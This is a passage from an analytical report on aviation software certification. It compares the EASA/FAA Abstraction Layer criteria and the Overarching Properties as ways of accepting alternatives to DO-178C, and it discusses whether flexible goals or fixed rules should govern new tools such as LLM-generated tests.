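EASA's announcement of a webinar on the subject (2024) acknowledges that the current guidance "may present a barrier to the adoption of new technologies". *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (EASA and FAA, 2023) mentions complaints that the standards are inflexible, prescriptive and burdensome, but calls this feedback "anecdotal", which also describes most of the evidence on barriers.

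### Twenty criteria for other standards

In June 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a task force with industry to work out how to judge alternatives to DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware. The task force asked what each activity in those standards achieves and why it is necessary. From the answers it produced the Abstraction Layer, 20 criteria for judging another standard, with more demanding versions for more critical software.

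One criterion, for example, requires the process to detect unintended functions. The process must define a suitable way to measure how much of the software the requirements-based tests cover, and someone must explain or remove any code the tests missed. The published summary of this criterion doesn't name MC/DC. For a decision as small as the interlock's, an alternative standard might call for testing all eight input combinations, which would be a stronger test than MC/DC.

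The criteria could help a company that wants to reuse software from another industry. EASA and FAA give the example of a graphics driver developed for cars under ISO 26262. Under their proposal, the car standard would have to go through these steps before it became an accepted means of compliance:

1. Industry bodies nominate the standard and form a working group with the authorities.
2. The group compares the standard with the 20 criteria and lists the gaps.
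3. Companies try it on example software, research projects or pilot certifications, to find out whether they can fill the gaps at a reasonable cost.
4. The authorities draft common guidance and use it on enough real projects to gain confidence.
5. EASA and the FAA start their formal procedures for issuing guidance.

This process is careful but slow. The task force took more than four years just to write and refine the criteria. According to Duvivier's *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"* (2024), the task force tried the criteria on ISO 26262, but that assessment was incomplete and the authorities haven't published it. The FAA's *Abstraction Layer Information* (2024) page mentions no alternative standard that has completed the process.

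The criteria also offer little help to a company with a new test generator. They apply to whole standards and published methods, and the authorities don't plan to use them for individual products because different teams might reach inconsistent results. They don't cover AI or machine learning either.

### Three properties in place of a checklist

A more radical proposal began with an FAA workshop in 2015. The participants tried to reduce the objectives for software, hardware and systems to a few general ones, and ended up with three Overarching Properties. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes these as a new way of expressing old principles.

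| Property | What the developer must show | An interlock without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people need, including what the safety assessment requires | The specification has only the "only if" requirement, so software that never opens the reverser would satisfy it |
| Correctness | The product does what is written, in all foreseeable operating conditions | The code opens the reverser in flight when the maintenance switch is on |
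| Innocuity | Any part that the written behaviour doesn't require causes no unacceptable harm | The leftover bench-mode line can open the reverser |

These properties focus attention on the right problems. MCAS would have been hard to approve under an honest assessment of intent, however well the code matched its requirements. The properties also don't favour any technique, so a developer could support a claim of correctness with tests, a proof or a qualified checker, as long as the argument was convincing.

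Daw and Holloway list case studies that include a drone geofencing system, the control software for an aircraft's auxiliary power unit and a code generator that needed the strictest tool qualification. The generator's developers based their argument on the risks of that particular tool instead of working through every item in DO-330. In another case study, researchers could show innocuity for a neural network that monitored a battery, but they couldn't fully show the other two properties because the training data might not have been representative.

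Daw and Holloway conclude that real projects are using the properties successfully. However, Holloway helped develop the properties, and the two describe their case studies as exploring how the properties could become a means of compliance. The case studies show that engineers can build such arguments, but not that authorities would routinely accept them or that the work would be cheaper.

The hardest part is deciding whether an argument is good enough. The group behind the properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, but case studies showed flaws in that approach, so the group published the properties without the criteria. Guidance on building and assessing the arguments followed in 2022. Graydon and Lehman encountered the same difficulty with assurance arguments written by LLMs.

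### Flexible goals or fixed rules

Flexible goals let a developer use better evidence as soon as it exists. If a proof covers every input to a function, requiring unit tests too may add cost without adding much safety. Rules that lag too far behind technology can also lose their authority. One Common Criteria developer warned Ferreira and colleagues of a future in which "everyone's gonna get waivers and no one's gonna care".

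Fixed rules make decisions more predictable. According to Duvivier, the authorities still want detailed standards because these make assessments less subjective, keep competition fair and avoid "endless discussions". Small companies benefit as much as the authorities do, because they can estimate the cost of meeting a list of objectives but not the cost of persuading an evaluator they have never met.

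Common Criteria lacked the detail needed to keep evaluations consistent. Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluators in different places reached noticeably different judgments, and that vendors could choose their own laboratory, which gave them a reason to look for a lenient one. The scheme's managers responded by specifying the required tests for each type of product more exactly. They hoped that replacing documents that people had to interpret would cut evaluations from years to months. DO-178C experts described much more consistent decisions, and partly credited shared policies, training and yearly meetings between evaluators.

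A program can check whether every requirement has a test or whether coverage has reached 100%, but deciding whether an unfamiliar argument is convincing takes a person with time and expertise. Replacing fixed objectives with general goals could therefore make it harder to automate the approval of each release, even if it makes new tools easier to introduce.

Flexibility and detailed rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. Airbus began replacing unit tests with proofs before aviation had detailed rules for doing so, and the formal methods supplement later set out what other companies would have to show. Companies could introduce LLMs that write tests in the same way, with a few closely supervised projects first and a published list of conditions afterwards. For later companies, the list will probably matter more than the flexibility, because they can use it to work out what the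 evidence will cost before they commit to the tool.
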